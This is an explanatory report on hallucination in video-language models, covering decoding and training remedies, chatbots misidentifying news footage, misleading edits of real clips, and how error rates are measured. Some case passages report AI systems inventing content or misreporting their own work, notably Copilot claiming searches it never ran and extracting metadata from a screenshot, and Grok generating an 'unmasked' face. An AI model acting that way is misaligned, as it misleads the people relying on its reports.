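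The remedy evens out the attention weights across frames while the model generates its answer. In the middle and later layers, it measures how far each frame's weight falls below that of the anchor frame, the one the model favours. It then raises the weights of all frames, with the largest increase for those furthest behind. On two parts of VideoHallucer, the anchor frame's share of Video-LLaVA's visual attention fell from 75% to 20%, and accuracy rose from 21.3% to 43.2%. Each answer took about 6% longer in a timing test. Newer models gained less. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, rose from 72.1% to 75.8% on EventHallusion.

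Some of the gains are hard to interpret. For the Qwen models, Liu and colleagues report results only on the VideoHallucer questions that contain a hallucination, where Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 75.8% to 79.5%. A model that simply answered no more often would also improve on those questions. Video-LLaVA's results on EventHallusion may reflect this, as its score rose from 41.2% to 77.5% on the misleading questions but fell from 58.0% to 46.6% on the mixed videos. However, its full paired score on VideoHallucer rose from 16.9% to 31.8%, which answering no more often would not produce by itself.

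Cai and colleagues had measured 27.9% for the same unaltered model on the same test. Differences in set-up can evidently change a score by ten points, so only before-and-after comparisons within one paper are safe to use.

### Detail lost in storage

With long videos, a model often answers from stored notes rather than the footage. Ji and colleagues took 2,131 questions that their memory system, HOMER, had answered wrongly and had a language model identify the stage where each first went wrong. Stored memory caused over 80% of the errors on videos filmed from a robot's viewpoint and 77% on web videos. In roughly half of these cases, HOMER searched the right part of its memory but the notes were too coarse. In the rest, HOMER had never recorded the fact. The shares are approximate because a language model made the judgements, but storage caused far more errors than any other stage.

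HOMER chooses three still frames from each 30-second clip, partly for sharpness. Fast movement causes blur, so a frame of one person snatching something from another would score worse than a frame of the two standing still. In a trial on 600 questions, adding the stills barely changed overall accuracy, which was 44.0% with them and 44.5% without.

When a note is missing, the model may respond that it has no answer, which results in an omission, or fill the gap from its priors, which results in an invention. Ji and colleagues attributed 7% of the errors on the robot videos and 12% on the web videos to the final answer, where the system had found enough evidence but confused one person with another or added unsupported details.

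### Which models these scores describe

Most of the 2026 scores above come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers favour these models because they can run and modify them on their own machines. They are much smaller than the leading commercial models of late 2026, so their scores should not be used as estimates of those systems' error rates.

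Larger models may do better. The best EventHallusion result that Huang and colleagues list is 91.9%, by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is newer but small, got 72.1% in Liu and colleagues' set-up. Different researchers obtained the two figures, so the comparison is rough. It is also weak evidence of whether a model that scores well on an old test has stopped reporting events that the footage does not show, because researchers chose these clips to expose the models available at the time. A newsroom could still apply the design of the 2024 tests to whatever model it uses now.

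### Correcting the model's choice of words

Developers can try to weaken a prior without retraining the model. One method, contrastive decoding, runs the model twice, once with the video and once with a degraded version of it. A word that scores just as well without good pictures probably owes its score to the prior, so the method marks it down. The score of each candidate word w becomes

$$\tilde{z}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z(w) - \alpha\,z^{-}(w)$$

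Here z is the word's raw score with the proper video, z⁻ is its score with the degraded version, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "hands" scores 2.0 and "snatches" 1.8, so the model would write "hands". With the degraded video, "hands" drops only to 1.9, but "snatches" drops to 0.8. If α is 1, the corrected scores are 2.1 for "hands" and 2.8 for "snatches", so the model correctly writes "snatches". A further rule excludes any word that was very unlikely with the proper video, since the subtraction could otherwise favor words that make no sense.

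Much depends on how the degraded version is made. Earlier methods dropped frames or played the video backwards. Cai and colleagues tailor it to each video and question:

1. The encoder turns the frames into lists of numbers as usual.
2. The software measures what fraction of the model's attention goes to those numbers just before it writes its first word.
3. It adjusts the numbers in small steps, each chosen to reduce that fraction, and stops before they drift too far from the original.
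4. It keeps the adjusted numbers as the degraded version for the whole answer.
5. For every word, the model scores the candidates with both versions, and the software combines the scores by the formula above and picks the highest.

They tested the method on four open models. The scores are percentages, and those for EventHallusion include written descriptions as well as yes-or-no answers.

| Model | VideoHallucer, before | After | EventHallusion, before | After |
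|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.5 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.0 | 53.3 | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 27.9 | 32.0 | 23.4 | 35.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 26.4 | 25.7 | 32.9 | 52.2 |

Three of the models improved substantially on EventHallusion. Gains on the paired test were small, and one model got slightly worse on it. The strongest of the four still failed almost half the pairs after the adjustments. Random adjustments of the same size did not help Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VideoHallucer, which suggests that the targeted steps matter.

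In timing tests on two of the models, the method took about four to six times as long as ordinary generation. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial service do not have. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot repair errors that come from missed visual evidence. If the sampled frames skip the snatch, both versions of the video lack it, so comparing them cannot bring it out.

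### Training against the prior

A developer who controls the training can address the problem earlier. Poppi and colleagues, a team from Amazon Prime Video and Italian universities, generate sets of clips that start from the same still frame and differ only in what happens next. A language model proposes several plausible actions, an image editor creates an image of how each one ends, and a video generator produces about three seconds of movement between the starting frame and that image. Because the setting is the same in every clip, a model can't use it to guess the action.

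They then trained models on about 26,000 comparisons of two kinds. In the first, the clip stays the same and the model is rewarded for preferring the correct description to a false one. In the second, the description stays the same and the model is rewarded for rating it more likely with the matching clip than with a clip of a different action. A model that ignores the clip can't succeed at the second kind, because it would rate the description equally likely with either clip.

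The training raised InternVL3-9B's score on EventHallusion from 64.6% to 73.7% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 70.1% to 72.5%. Most of the gain came from comparing descriptions, which alone brought the two models to 73.5% and 72.7%. Comparing clips helped more with the order of events. On the watermelon-style clips of VideoHallu, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained one point and InternVL3-9B lost about one, so neither became much better at accepting an outcome that defies physics. InternVL3-9B's score for matching captions to videos on a general test fell from 76.7% to 69.5%.

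The training material also contains errors. Human evaluators checked 300 of the team's held-out examples and judged 87.8% of the labels correct, 6.8% ambiguous and 5.4% wrong. The clips are also short and show one action each, or a few joined together, unlike footage of a council meeting, where several people act at once.

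## What footage cannot tell a model about the world

Suppose the last shot of the library item reaches a model without the word ARCHIVE or the reporter's explanation. "Children read in a library" would be a correct description, but adding "this week" would make it wrong by three years, even though it would fit the pictures just as well. The first description needs only visual grounding, or support from what particular frames or sounds contain. Adding the date also requires real-world grounding, the knowledge of place, date, identity and circumstance that the footage alone does not supply. Training a model to rely less on its priors can improve visual grounding, but it cannot add a date that the pictures lack. Amazon's *Fallout* recap failed at real-world grounding when it mistook a retro-styled future for the 1950s.

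### One clip of a street protest

On 13 September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police posted a video of officers with riot shields clashing with a crowd at a barrier, and captioned it as that day's "Unite the Kingdom" rally on Whitehall. A user on X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot on the site, when and where the footage came from. Grok answered that it appeared to show an anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square on 26 September 2020. According to *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025), a fact check by the British charity Full Fact, a number of users spread the same claim, although Grok gave the correct date in many other replies.

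A crowd, a line of police and a London street could appear in footage of either event. The news agency PA tested the claim by matching details in the clip with records from other sources, and The Independent published the check as *Fact check* (2025). The table below combines PA's evidence with Full Fact's.

| Question | What the clip shows | What needs outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | Police with shields, a crowd at a barrier, England flags | What led to the clash |
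| Where? | A statue with an inscribed plinth | That this statue stands at the junction of Whitehall and Horse Guards Avenue |
| Which year? | A pavement without builders' hoarding | Street View images with hoarding there in 2018, 2019 and 2022, and none by July 2024 |
| Which day and hour? | The marking G-POLF in a corner; shadows | Flight data for that police helicopter; the sun's position |
| Whose protest? | Flags | The police statement and other reports of the rally |
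| Real or staged? | Nothing conclusive | Bystanders' videos of the same place |

The shadows roughly matched those expected at 2.49 p.m. on 13 September, but they cannot distinguish 2025 from 2020 because the sun is in almost the same position at the same time and date each year. The missing hoarding is better evidence against 2020. The flight data are better still, because they place the helicopter a few metres west of the junction at 2.49 p.m., 13 minutes before the police posted the video. PA found no other recording of the exact incident, but it found videos of the same spot from around that time, including one that seems to show the aftermath.

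A model could have learned in training where the statue stands, but it would have to look up the helicopter's movements that afternoon because they happened after it was trained. The police replied on X that the place was "quite obviously not Trafalgar Square" and posted a labelled comparison. Full Fact asked X for comment but published no reply.

### How chatbots did on news photographs

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center tested seven chatbots on ten pictures by agency photojournalists for *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). They asked whether each picture was real, and for its location, date and source. All ten were authentic and widely published, so a fact-checker could have found the details fairly quickly through reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online. An answer counted as a success only if it gave the right location, date and photographer.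 Of 280 queries, 14 (5%) succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5, then the newest model in the test, succeeded just over a quarter of the time.

That standard is stricter than most editors need, since a wrong photographer's name does less harm than a wrong country. The models did best on location, worse on date and worst on photographer, so more than 5% of the answers would have been of some use. But the models also did poorly on the simpler question of whether a photograph was real. Every model labelled at least one real photograph as AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so with six of the ten. Models sometimes gave different answers for a downloaded copy and a screenshot of the same picture.

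Chatbots can be good at working out where a picture was taken. The investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 models on its own holiday photographs, scoring each answer from 0 to 10, and found Google's AI Mode the most capable. In an earlier Bellingcat trial, mentioned by the Tow Center, three OpenAI models outperformed Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. Road signs, vegetation and building styles help identify the place even if no copy of the picture exists online. They are much less useful for working out the date, because most streets change little from one year to the next.

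Companies have since replaced many of the models in these tests. Several chatbots still gave wrong answers when Full Fact (2026) asked them about fake content and false claims circulating online, in some cases after the charity had published its own checks.

### Why the wrong event comes back

Reverse image search computes a kind of fingerprint from a picture's colours, shapes and textures, and looks for the same fingerprint elsewhere. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test instead wrote a description of the picture, turned it into search terms, and refined those until they reached an answer. But one description can fit many pictures. An OpenAI model matched a photograph of a kitchen in Morocco, damaged in the 2023 earthquake, to one of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, because both showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

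A single detail can also mislead the search. Perplexity used a Spanish number plate, the architecture and the muddy water to correctly identify a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia. Grok noticed much the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt with "Venice Beach" on it. Because the rest of the picture looked European, it concluded that the photograph showed floods in Venice, Italy. Once a model had the wrong place, it often got the date and photographer wrong as well.

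When a description fits two events equally well, the model's priors may decide between them. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

D is the description, and A and B are the candidate events. Suppose D is "a starving child in her mother's arms", A is a famine in Yemen and B is one in Gaza. The description fits both equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. If captions in the training data link such pictures to Yemen 20 times as often as to Gaza (an invented figure), the odds are 20 to 1 for Yemen, whatever the picture really shows. A vague description leaves chatbots similarly dependent on past captions, although they don't calculate these odds. The problem is worse for new events, because the training data may contain no captions about them.

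The pattern fits a mistake about a photograph of nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, taken in Gaza City on 2 August 2025 by Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in 2018. Grok eventually acknowledged the error, then repeated it the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI, also placed the picture in Yemen, although its training included AFP articles. The two companies' models may have made the same mistake because they learned from similar captions, or Le Chat may have picked up Grok's answer, which had already spread widely online.

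The Tow Center found a similar error in identifying a person. Most of the chatbots it tested recognised the Vatican in a photograph of Pope Leo XIV but mistook him for a predecessor, usually Francis. The researchers suggest this may be because far more pictures of earlier popes have been published.

Resemblance to other footage may explain why Grok gave three accounts of one video after an attack on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) found that Grok placed the video in Peshawar in 2014, in Kabul in 2021 and finally in Minab. A journalist confirmed Minab by geolocation, which matches features in a picture to a map. Grok attributed the confusion to "similarities with footage from Kabul 2021", but this is weak evidence because a chatbot's explanation of its own answers can be as unreliable as the answers themselves. In the Tow Center's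 test, Microsoft's Copilot listed several searches it had never run and concluded that a picture of the Myanmar earthquake showed a cathedral in Moscow.

In other cases the model confirms a false claim that is already circulating. On 9 March 2026 an X user posted video of a fire in Glasgow with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv, and Grok confirmed the caption. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) matched the clip to Glasgow footage that the BBC had used. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Kłamią?* (2026), Grok had cited CNN, Reuters and Al Jazeera, although CNN and Reuters had reported that the fire was in Glasgow. An editor can use a list of reputable sources to decide where to look, but still has to open them.

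Some wrong identifications start with a failure to describe the picture. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that, after the Bondi Beach shooting in December 2025, Grok described a verified clip of a bystander wrestling a gun from an attacker as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree. Anyone watching the clip could see that this was wrong. TNX Africa's *Australia shooting* reports that xAI answered AFP's request for comment with an automated message.

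These errors can discredit accurate reporting. Another of Grok's answers misidentified an Associated Press photograph of a girl begging for food, taken in Gaza in 2025, as one from Iraq in 2014. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that many users repeated the answer to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported.

### Faces and objects that no camera recorded

Software that "enhances" unclear footage has to add detail that the camera did not record. If a face 100 pixels wide and 100 high is shrunk to 10 by 10, each remaining pixel replaces a hundred original ones. A huge number of different faces would shrink to the same small picture, so the picture can't show which of them was there. The software produces a likely face based on the pictures in its training data. If the person is wearing a mask, the footage contains even less information, because the camera never recorded the skin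 beneath it.

In January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in eyewitness videos, but within hours people were sharing an image that appeared to show him without it. NPR (2026) reports that Grok seems to have generated the image after X users asked the chatbot to "unmask" him. PolitiFact (2026), a US fact-checking organisation, confirmed that Grok had filled in part of the man's face in such images and judged the results fictional. Online posts also linked the agent to the name Steve Grove, which is the name of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*'s publisher. The newspaper had to state that the agent had no known affiliation with it.

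An expert quoted by NPR warns that enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details while producing a clear image. This clarity is a problem for reviewers because it makes the enhanced image look like better evidence than the original and removes the blur that showed how little the camera captured.

The same thing can happen to hands and objects. Later that month, federal agents in Minneapolis shot Alex Pretti, and an AI-enhanced still from a real video of the shooting spread online. An agent's head and hands were missing from the still, and a leg had merged with a gun on the ground, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026). Videos from other angles can help because they may have recorded what the first camera missed. PolitiFact used several to establish what Pretti was holding before agents tackled him, and they show a phone, not his handgun.

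### How far search and metadata close the gap

Reverse image search works well for pictures that news organisations have published. DW used it to trace the picture of the girl in Gaza to the Associated Press, whose metadata (the details stored with a picture) gave the time and place. It can also disprove a date, because footage cannot be newer than its earliest copy online. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* showed that an image could not be of a march on 16 May because it had been online since at least February.

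A search that finds no earlier copy of an image proves much less than one that does. In the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph from Gaza AI-generated partly because it had not found the picture in reputable outlets. In March 2026 Grok identified a new video of burning streets in Tehran as a 2017 fire in Los Angeles, and human checkers made the same mistake in a note by X users meant to correct misleading posts. RTVE's *¿Por qué haces caso a Grok?* (2026) found no earlier copies of the video, and a BBC journalist established its location.

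Adding AI to the search tool can introduce errors. Full Fact's *Fact check* reports that the AI summaries Google Lens shows with its results gave false information about videos supposedly from several wars. An editor is safer opening the matching pages than relying on the summary.

The difficulty is greater for edited video. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 222 manipulated videos, letting the models search the web for related footage. The test included only videos whose manipulation GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could not detect from the pictures alone. With search, GPT-5.5 did best, identifying 61.4% of the false points and fully explaining 43.2% of the videos. It fully explained 84% of the videos that spliced in real footage under a false time, place or attribution. Search evidently supplied much of the information missing from the pictures.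 Three researchers with editing experience, also allowed to search, fully explained 37.0% of a 54-video subset, so the task is hard for people too.

Searching by description often failed with news photographs, but here it found the source footage for up to 60% of the videos, compared with 26% for reverse image search with Google Lens. This is perhaps because an agency photograph may appear unchanged on many news pages, while a frame from an ordinary web video probably appears on few. Yu and colleagues warn that a query summarising a misleading video may retrieve more of the same misinformation. Accuracy peaked at six rounds of searching, after which irrelevant results derailed the analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrongly flagged 16.7% of 60 authentic videos, and two Claude models wrongly flagged 5%.

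Search can introduce an error even when the footage is genuine. After the Bondi shooting, a newly created website posing as an Australian news outlet misidentified the bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, as Edward Crabtree. Grok repeated the false name, according to Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*. The risk is highest just after an event, when there are few reliable reports to outweigh a false one.

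Metadata helps only if it reaches the model and the model uses it properly. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's camera data, yet Copilot claimed to have extracted such data from one. Even genuine metadata may not be enough. *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata* (Peterka and Bohacek, 2025) tested whether six language models could judge if a picture belonged with a news story, using images with recorded origins. The models showed promise in judging whether the place was relevant, but did worse with the date and time.

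The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that, in tests on written claims, web search helped inconsistently, extra reasoning helped little, and evidence selected in advance by people helped more. A broadcaster's logs can serve as that kind of evidence for its own footage.

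## False accounts assembled from real clips

An assembly error is a false impression that an editor or a system creates by choosing, ordering or narrating authentic clips. Three clips from the library item can produce one: the crowd outside the town hall, the council leader's promise to keep the library open this year, and the steward snatching the petition. The item shows these events in the order they happened.

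If an editor shows the crowd protesting, then a steward snatching a campaigner's petition, then the leader making a promise, the council appears to give way to protest. In reverse order, the leader offers reassurance, the steward silences the campaigner, and angry residents gather outside, so the council appears to turn the town against it. Both accounts are false, even though neither contains generated pictures, altered sound or narration. The crowd gathered first, then the leader spoke, and the steward snatched the petition after that.

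A reviewer who checks the clips one at a time will pass both the true version and the false one. Three clips can make 15 different cuts: three that use one clip, six that use two and six that use all three. The reviewer judges each clip the same way wherever it appears in the cut, so this check cannot tell a true order from a false one. A false claim, such as that the promise followed the snatch, is about how two clips relate, so it cannot be found by checking either clip alone.

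Recording times would expose both versions, but a cut can be inaccurate even when its clips are in the right order. Showing the crowd and then the promise, without the snatch, suggests a town hearing good news. A cut can also be accurate when its clips are out of order, since an editor may open on the snatch and then explain how the meeting reached that point. The reviewer has to ask what viewers will infer from each join, and then look for support in the original footage.

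### Six editing operations

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether models can explain misleading videos. It includes six ways to make a video misleading by editing alone. Omission, inversion and montage rework a single video, while the others combine several. The table applies each to the library item and gives the share of false points that GPT-5.5, the best model overall, identified using web search. Each test video has three to five false points.

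| Operation | What the editor does | In the library item | Points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective omission | Removes a critical part, which changes the meaning of the rest | Cut the snatch, so the meeting looks calm | 72.9% |
| Causal inversion | Reorders events to reverse cause and effect | Put the promise after the snatch | 55.3% |
| Manipulative montage | Rearranges and re-paces shots to create an unsupported impression, without reversing a particular cause | Cut rapidly between the crowd and the leader, as if under siege | 74.0% |
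| Narrative fabrication | Joins unrelated videos into a story that none of them shows | Add removal vans from another town, as if the council were emptying the library | 82.2% |
| Magnitude manipulation | Adds other footage to make an event look more or less serious | Add a far larger crowd from another protest | 98.9% |
| Contextual fabrication | Splices real footage into a false time, place or attribution | Present the old shot of the children as current | 88.5% |

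There are only about 25 videos for each operation, so small differences between the scores mean little, but the low score for causal inversion is harder to dismiss. It may be low because a reordered video contains the same shots as its source and differs only in their sequence. In the most common failure of the search process, the model retrieved the right video but described the wrong manipulation. It also often stopped searching as soon as it had a matching source. The models were better at spotting a wrong date or attribution than at noticing that a new order had turned a positive story into a negative one.

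The three researchers who attempted part of the benchmark had the most trouble with combined footage. They found 48.0% of the false points in those videos and fully explained 27.8% of them. A person may sense that a sequence is wrong without being able to trace every shot in it.

Software that looks for traces of tampering does not solve the problem, because there are none to find when every frame is a real photograph. Yu and colleagues ran two detectors of AI-generated images on their videos. When they averaged the results across frames or took a majority vote, the detectors flagged almost none of the manipulated videos. When one suspicious frame was enough to flag a video, the detectors flagged more manipulated videos, but also 55.0% and 78.3% of the authentic ones.

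The six operations do not include a separate type for mismatches between words and pictures. Contextual fabrication comes closest, but a voiceover that gives the wrong date can mislead even if the shot it accompanies is uncut.

### The same result without intent

Yu and colleagues studied deliberate deception and recruited nine professional editors to make the edited videos by hand. The scores therefore measure how well models cope with skilled deception, not how often an automatic editor misleads by accident.

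An automatic editor can still make the same cuts by following ordinary instructions, without any intent to deceive. A limit of 60 seconds forces it to drop material, and it may drop the snatch. If asked for a strong opening, it may move the snatch to the front, ahead of the promise. If the script mentions protesters, its search of the archive may return a larger crowd from another year. Each choice is reasonable for a system that works from captions and a script, as the assembling pipelines described earlier do.

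Accidental errors may be easier to notice than deliberate ones, because nobody has tried to hide the joins between clips. But when software makes a misleading cut by accident, there may be nobody who knows what it conceals, as a deceptive editor would, and a reviewer who trusts the tool has little reason to ask.

### The Fallout recap

Amazon announced Video Recaps in November 2025 as a test for some of the English-language series it produces. Each recap combined narration, dialogue and music to remind viewers of the previous season. Engadget's *Amazon pulls its bad AI video recaps after Fallout fallout* lists the five series in the test: *Fallout*, *Bosch*, *Upload*, *The Rig* and *Tom Clancy's Jack Ryan*.

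TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault* describes two significant errors in the *Fallout* recap. In one, the synthetic narrator placed flashbacks to 2077 in the 1950s. The series takes place after a nuclear war, and the flashbacks show life before the bombs fell, in an imagined future that resembles the American past because of its 1950s-style designs. The footage came from the series, and only the narration was wrong. This is the failure of real-world grounding mentioned earlier, although here the narration had to match the dates of a fictional world.

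The other error changed the season's ending. A character called the Ghoul offers the heroine, Lucy, a choice between staying behind and joining him on a journey to find her father. The recap said she had to "die or leave with him". The line may have been meant to convey that the wasteland is dangerous, but a viewer would take it as a threat that the Ghoul never made. In shortening the scene, the recap also misrepresented the relationship on which the next season would build.

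Viewers found the errors. TV Insider's *Amazon Pulls AI-Powered ‘Fallout’ Recap After Angering Fanbase* quotes a Reddit user who noticed the wrong decade while watching. According to The A.V. Club's *Amazon nukes AI-generated Fallout recaps*, the games publication GamesRadar then reported the problem, drawing on posts from Reddit and X. Amazon withdrew the recap on a Friday in December, shortly before the second season began on the 17th. Engadget then found no recaps for any of the five titles on the web version of Prime Video.

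These viewers could catch the errors because they remembered the series well enough to compare the recap with it. Amazon made the recap for people who needed a reminder, and those people were the least likely to notice errors. A news video about a council meeting may have hardly any viewers who attended the meeting and could make the same comparison.

Very little is known about what happened inside Amazon. Engadget asked why the recaps had disappeared but recorded no answer, and TecnoAndroid's *Prime Video ritira i recap AI dopo errori clamorosi in Fallout* reports that Prime Video made no official comment. No public account establishes whether anyone compared the recap with the series before release. There may have been no reviewer, or a reviewer may have missed the errors or accepted them in a test product. Each possibility calls for a different remedy. The case is good evidence that a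 major company released an assembled video with obvious errors, but it doesn't show how well human review works.

### News stories in sixty seconds

In 2026 the US news outlet Straight Arrow tried a similar kind of summary on news articles. Google's NotebookLM, a research assistant that works from material the user supplies, had just gained a feature that makes short explanatory videos. For *Google’s new AI converts news stories to TikTok videos*, Straight Arrow gave NotebookLM links to published articles, with no guidance about their content, and asked the reporters who wrote them to judge the videos. Because NotebookLM worked from articles rather than footage, the test tells us more about how it selects and narrates a story than about how it cuts clips.

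The reporters largely found the videos informative and often accurate, but several said their stories had lost something essential. Kennedy Sessions had written about settlements for abuse in New York prisons. Her video gave a man's age as 20, which had been his age when he entered prison. As with the *Fallout* flashbacks, the narration attached a detail to the wrong time. The pictures included a grey hallway, a barred window and a hospital bed under a tattered sheet. They created an effect Sessions called "spooky", but they are not evidence of what happened to the people in her story.

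Other faults came from what the system included or left out. Olivia Marble's article on the end of a federal solar loan programme gave several points of view. The video based on it made one dominant, dropped the counterarguments and left out the main news, that the Trump administration was taking the loans away. Maggie Reynolds had reported on a dispute over begging in Dover, Delaware. The video based on her report focused on one person and described residents as "aggressively" and "desperately" pushing for a new law, words she had not used and her reporting did not support.

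Keaton Peters had spent two months on a story about Texas ranchers worried about a planned power line. He thought the video explained one technical question well. But it did not attribute the explanation to the people at one ranch or mention that the power company disputed it, so their experience sounded like established fact. It also missed the point of the story, which was land rights.

Reporters know their own stories, so they are well placed to notice omissions but may also be harder to satisfy than other viewers. A handful of articles is too few to establish an error rate. Peters and Reynolds acknowledged that people also find it difficult to fit a complicated story into a minute.

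### When testers find the errors and the product still goes out

The Washington Post's review is better documented than Amazon's. In December 2025 the newspaper launched "Your Personal Podcast", which turns its articles into audio programmes with AI hosts. Listeners choose the topics and length. The system uses no footage, but it still has to select reporting, reorder it and write the words that connect it. Within 48 hours, staff had found invented and misattributed quotations, according to Tani's article for the news site Semafor, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (2025). As in Peters' video, some programmes separated a statement from its speaker, in this case by presenting a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position.

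The Post had seen problems before the launch. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, disclosed an internal review in which between 68% and 84% of scripts failed over three rounds of testing. These figures probably overstate the share with serious errors, because testers were trying to find as many problems as possible and had been told to fail a script when in doubt, and a failed script might contain one fault or many. The review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much without adding risk.

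The product team still recommended a release, with a label warning listeners that the tool was unfinished and could make errors. A spokesperson told Semafor that this is how companies develop digital products, and that the podcast was still a test version. That defence is weaker for invented quotations than for a feature that sometimes fails to load, because listeners cannot tell from a general warning which quotations to distrust. Editors objected strongly, and the Post's head of standards, Karen Pensiero, told colleagues that the mistakes were frustrating.

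Human reviewers found many faults here, but the organisation decided that the faults were not a reason to hold back the product. More or better reviewers would not have changed that decision.

### The Panorama edit

People make assembly errors without AI. Days before the 2024 US presidential election, the BBC's current affairs series *Panorama* broadcast *Trump: A Second Chance?*, a documentary by an outside production company. It included part of Donald Trump's speech on 6 January 2021, before some of his supporters stormed the Capitol. As Melley (2025) explains in *BBC apologizes to Trump over misleading edit*, the film-makers joined three quotations from two sections of the speech, almost an hour apart, so they sounded like a single statement in which Trump urged supporters to march with him and "fight like hell". The edit left out a passage in which he said he wanted them to demonstrate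 peacefully.

Trump said all the words in the edit, but the splice cut out what came between them, including a qualification that many viewers would have considered important. In the benchmark's terms, this was selective omission from a single source. A reviewer who checked only whether each quotation was authentic would have found nothing wrong.

The BBC's senior committee on editorial standards discussed the edit in January and May 2025. The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, wrote in a letter to Parliament that committee members had expressed concern (*BBC chair's letter to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in full*, BBC News). BBC News had told them the edit was meant to convey the speech's message and help the audience understand how Trump's supporters had received it. The committee took the matter no further at that stage, partly because the programme had attracted little audience feedback.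 Shah conceded that more formal action would have been better.

That changed in November, after a memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the committee, leaked. More than 500 complaints followed. The BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned, and Shah apologised for an "error of judgement", accepting that the edit had given the impression of a direct call for violence. Prescott later told MPs that managers "did not accept there was a problem" with the programme, according to Roberts in *Donald Trump’s Reputation ‘Probably’ Not Tarnished By Panorama Edit, UK MPs Told*. The low level of audience feedback before the leak was poor evidence that the edit was sound. Few *Panorama* viewers would have known a speech of more than an hour well enough to notice a missing passage, whereas *Fallout* fans remembered the scene that the recap misdescribed.

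The BBC says it did not intend to create the false impression and did not defame Trump, who is suing it for $10 billion. In 2026 a federal judge allowed the defamation claim to proceed without deciding whether it was justified. WOKV's *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* quotes the judge's view that the film-makers were "creating something different than what was stated in the speech". He gave weight to how far apart the excerpts were, and noted that the BBC had had access to the whole speech for nearly three years.

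This edit shows that professional film-makers can make such an error with the full source available, and that later reviewers can recognise a concern without correcting the programme. One case is not enough to tell whether people make such errors more or less often than software. A visible break between the excerpts, or narration about the time between them, would have removed the false continuity, but viewers would still not have learned that Trump had also asked for a peaceful demonstration.

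## How often the errors occur in media tasks

### What an error rate counts

An error rate depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a local station has software describe ten of its news items in four sentences each, and an editor compares all 40 sentences with the footage. Seven drafts have no errors. The draft on a flower show gives five flowers the wrong colour, and the one on a football match gets the weather and the referee's shirt wrong. The draft on the library says the woman handed her petition to the steward, who in fact snatched it. The editor has found eight errors in three of the ten drafts and considers only the last error serious.

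| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per sentence | 8 / 40 | 0.2 |
| Errors per draft | 8 / 10 | 0.8 |
| Share of drafts with a serious error | 1 / 10 | 10% |

If the developer fixes the flower colours, the first two rates fall by more than half and the third stays at 10%. People need the number of errors per draft to budget editing time, and the share of drafts with a serious error to decide whether to publish them unchecked. That share depends on which errors are judged serious. Counts per sentence tend to leave out omissions.

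### Precision and recall

Two other measures separate wrong statements from missing ones. Precision is the share of stated details that are right, and recall is the share of needed details that the draft states:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct details stated}}{\text{all details stated}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{needed details stated correctly}}{\text{all needed details}}$$

Suppose the editor decides that an account of the library item needs eight details: the crowd outside the town hall, the council leader's promise, its limit to this year, the petition, the snatch, the interview, the children reading, and the age of that last shot. A short draft mentions only the crowd, the promise, the petition and the interview, all correctly, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. A longer draft adds the limit on the promise and the children reading. It also says that councillors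 voted, that the woman organised the petition, that the library opened in 1968 and that the steward apologised, none of which the footage supports. The longer draft has six of the eight needed details, so recall rises to 75%, but only six of its ten details are right, so precision falls to 60%.

Researchers often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Both drafts score 67%, although the longer one mainly needs deletions and the shorter one needs additions. Neither draft mentions the snatch or the age of the last shot, and those details count no more toward recall than the crowd does.

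### Audio description for films

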